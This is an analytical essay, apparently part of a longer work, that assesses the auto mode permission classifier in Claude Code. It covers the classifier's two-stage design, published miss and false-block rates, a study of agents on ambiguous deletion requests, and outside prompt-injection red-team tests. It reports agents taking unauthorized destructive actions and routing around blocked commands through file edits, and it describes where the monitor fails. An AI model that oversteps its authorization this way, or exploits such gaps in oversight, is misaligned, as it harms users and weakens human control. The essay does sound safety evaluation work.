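Neither the August announcement nor Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a shadow period or release criteria, though Anthropic may have had both without publishing them. The company says it spent several months testing whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, which is the closest thing to a criterion. It published that question together with the answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the target changed during testing. It also gave no maximum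 for misses or false blocks.

Anthropic describes something closer to a staged release than a shadow period. The classifier's verdicts took effect from the first day, but only for people who had turned on auto mode. Manual mode would have suited a shadow period well, because each time Claude Code asked a person about a command, the classifier could have recorded its own verdict for comparison with the person's decision.

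### What the classifier judges

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code always allows reading and searching files, along with commands that match a narrow rule the user has written. It suspends broad rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and calls to outside services. In current versions, it also judges edits to certain protected files inside the project.

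The classifier works in two stages, much like Anthropic's screening of conversations about weapons. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage can therefore allow a harmless action that the first stage flagged, but it can't catch a harmful one that the first stage allowed.

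Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from using them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Hostile instructions usually enter through tool results, such as the text of a web page, so a separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The classifier was worse at catching overreaching actions when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

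These restrictions also prevent the classifier from checking many facts. If the agent cancels a job called abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. A layer with the same restrictions would have had no basis for blocking the kettle refund.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so this part of the system fails closed.

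### Anthropic's first results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and published the error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

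The second stage cut the false blocks from about 850 to about 40. It also overruled some correct flags, which is why the misses went up. (A rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic's own staff, who may phrase their requests differently from customers. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%, as calculated earlier.

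In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force push, which can overwrite the history that other programmers rely on. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

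### Requests with unclear limits

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts that asked an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many items they seemed to cover, and whether a mistake would affect live systems. For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorized. A typical trap was a job with nearly the right name that belonged to someone else.

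The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Route | Unauthorized actions blocked | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked | Authorized actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, which skip the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Everything else | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Overall, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones. Among the actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Even a perfect classifier would have let through 36% of the unauthorized actions, because they never reached it. In the earlier formula, b is 36%, m is 70% and there was no downtime, so the system stopped 0.64 × 0.30, or 19%, of the unauthorized actions.

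The file edits partly reflect how the test worked. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it edited the file that listed the jobs or stored files. That file was the test system's actual record, so removing a line counted as a deletion. On a real cloud service, editing a local list would often delete nothing. The gap matters more for projects whose files control live systems.

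The false-block count also includes some disagreements more than once, because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled the actions. A person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44, and reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The classifier seemed more likely to flag broad commands than precise ones. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when the prompt covered a wide range. The reported intervals around these two figures overlap, although Ji and colleagues write that they don't. They acknowledge that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference.

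The same model safely completed 38 of the 128 tasks without any checks and 42 with auto mode. Each prompt was run once, so a difference of four tasks could be chance.

Anthropic's 17% and the 81% from Ji and colleagues come from different kinds of tests, and Ji and colleagues warn against reading their figure as a correction of Anthropic's. Anthropic collected cases of overreach that arose in its employees' work. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and counted everything the agent did, including the edits that auto mode exempts by design. Anthropic identified harmful actions by an employee's objection or a later flag, while Ji and colleagues used a fixed list of authorized targets. A programmer who mostly edits code in one project should expect conditions closer to Anthropic's, while an engineer who types vague requests about shared servers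 has reason to worry about the 81%.

### The case for the default

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove that they were careless, as Anthropic partly concedes, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. At the shop's original base rate of one harmful action in 200, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

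To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

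Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Testers also got worse as a session went on, stopping about 17% early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped very little in this study. People caught 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The two checks tended to miss the same commands, as the shop's two overlapping safety layers did.

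People might do better in their own work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and the test environment may have made danger seem less real. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used, so the 1,053 sessions may contain far fewer independent cases. The study also gives no matching figure for harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked. Still, these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

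The second piece of evidence comes from real sessions in May and June. Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

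These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often each mode caused harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would be 63 harmful sessions. If it flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more to flag, 2.4% would be 72. Auto mode would look safer on Anthropic's measure despite having more harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or safer projects.

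Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Auto mode caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across seen and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that the repairs generalize. The 7% figure is weaker evidence because it includes attacks Anthropic had used to make the repairs. Anthropic also warns against applying that figure to real traffic.

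The other tester, Trajectory Labs, planted malicious instructions in 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with auto mode off, because the models already refused nearly all of these attacks, so the checker had almost nothing to stop. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, zero successes is also compatible with a success rate of up to 4%.

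Willison (2026), a programmer who has long warned about attacks that use planted instructions, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on these attacks. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a security researcher has since reported a working attack outside the 72 scenarios, and Anthropic closed the report as "informative".

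All of these results are for versions that have since changed. In March the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6, and the requests that Claude Code itself sends now go to Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic was still adjusting auto mode in October and November. On October 7, for example, it withdrew an earlier change to the message an agent receives after a block. A change like that would require new evidence under MewDesign's rule.

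### Safer than the average user

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be the default because it protects people better than the prompts it replaces. This is persuasive for many users, since auto mode adds a safety layer for people who have switched off all checks and takes very little protection away from those who approve everything by reflex.

Comparing a checker with the average user is a weak test because the average user stops so few dangerous commands. A checker that stopped only 20% of them would have beaten the testers in the study, but few people would want it protecting a production database. One arrangement can be better than another even when both are too dangerous for the job.

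An average also doesn't show how careful users fare. Anthropic wrote in its first technical account that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. The later study is somewhat reassuring, because auto mode would have allowed only 6 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers stopped. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody knows whether those 143 testers were consistently careful or just happened to catch that one.

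Those commands were also obviously dangerous. A careful user's main advantage is knowing what they meant by a request, and Anthropic found that most of the classifier's misses came from misjudging consent. Ji and colleagues compared auto mode with no checks, not with users' own decisions, so there is no measurement of how well users would have handled the study's ambiguous requests.

Anthropic lets users switch back to manual mode and keeps any default they have pinned. This protects people who already know they want to review each action more than it protects newcomers, whose sessions start in auto mode with a notice.

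Total harm can also rise despite a lower miss rate if the agent does much more work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. In the study, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, so auto mode would miss as many as people did if agents proposed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands.

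Nothing published suggests an increase on that scale. Time between interruptions doesn't measure total work, and Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If dangerous proposals also rose by 25%, from 1,000 to 1,250, people would have allowed 864 of the original 1,000, while auto mode would allow about 138 of the 1,250. The harder problem is that nobody is watching when the agent runs overnight. A programmer at the keyboard might notice the first wrong deletion and stop the agent before the second. Anthropic's finding that the block rate doesn't fall in long sessions answers the worry about fatigue, but not the worry about missing supervision.

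Customers' experience doesn't show how often auto mode is right. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's first test, a session of 26 calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block. False blocks alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure, and somebody would have to check the blocks to learn how many were correct.

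Some harms are unacceptable even if people would have done much worse without the checker. Suppose the shop's programmer uses Claude Code on a computer that holds the password to the customer database. The shop had decided to accept missing at most 1.7% of wrongful deletions. Auto mode missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study, more than six times that limit. Testers missed 86%, but a customer whose records are deleted is still harmed, and never agreed to the programmer's settings.

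Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". It also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service, even when the user asks for them. To take those actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

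Several customers in Vorwerck's account already set their own limits. A Gusto engineer checks each call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Nuro's engineers use fixed rules to deny the most dangerous commands, and a manager at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and they may know more about the risks than most.

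The shop shouldn't depend on its programmer remembering this advice while working. It can keep the database password off that computer, or write a rule that denies deletions, which Claude Code enforces in every mode. Removing the password is safer, because a reworded command can get past a rule. The programmer can then leave auto mode on for ordinary coding, where a mistake usually means losing an hour's work and version control can restore the file.
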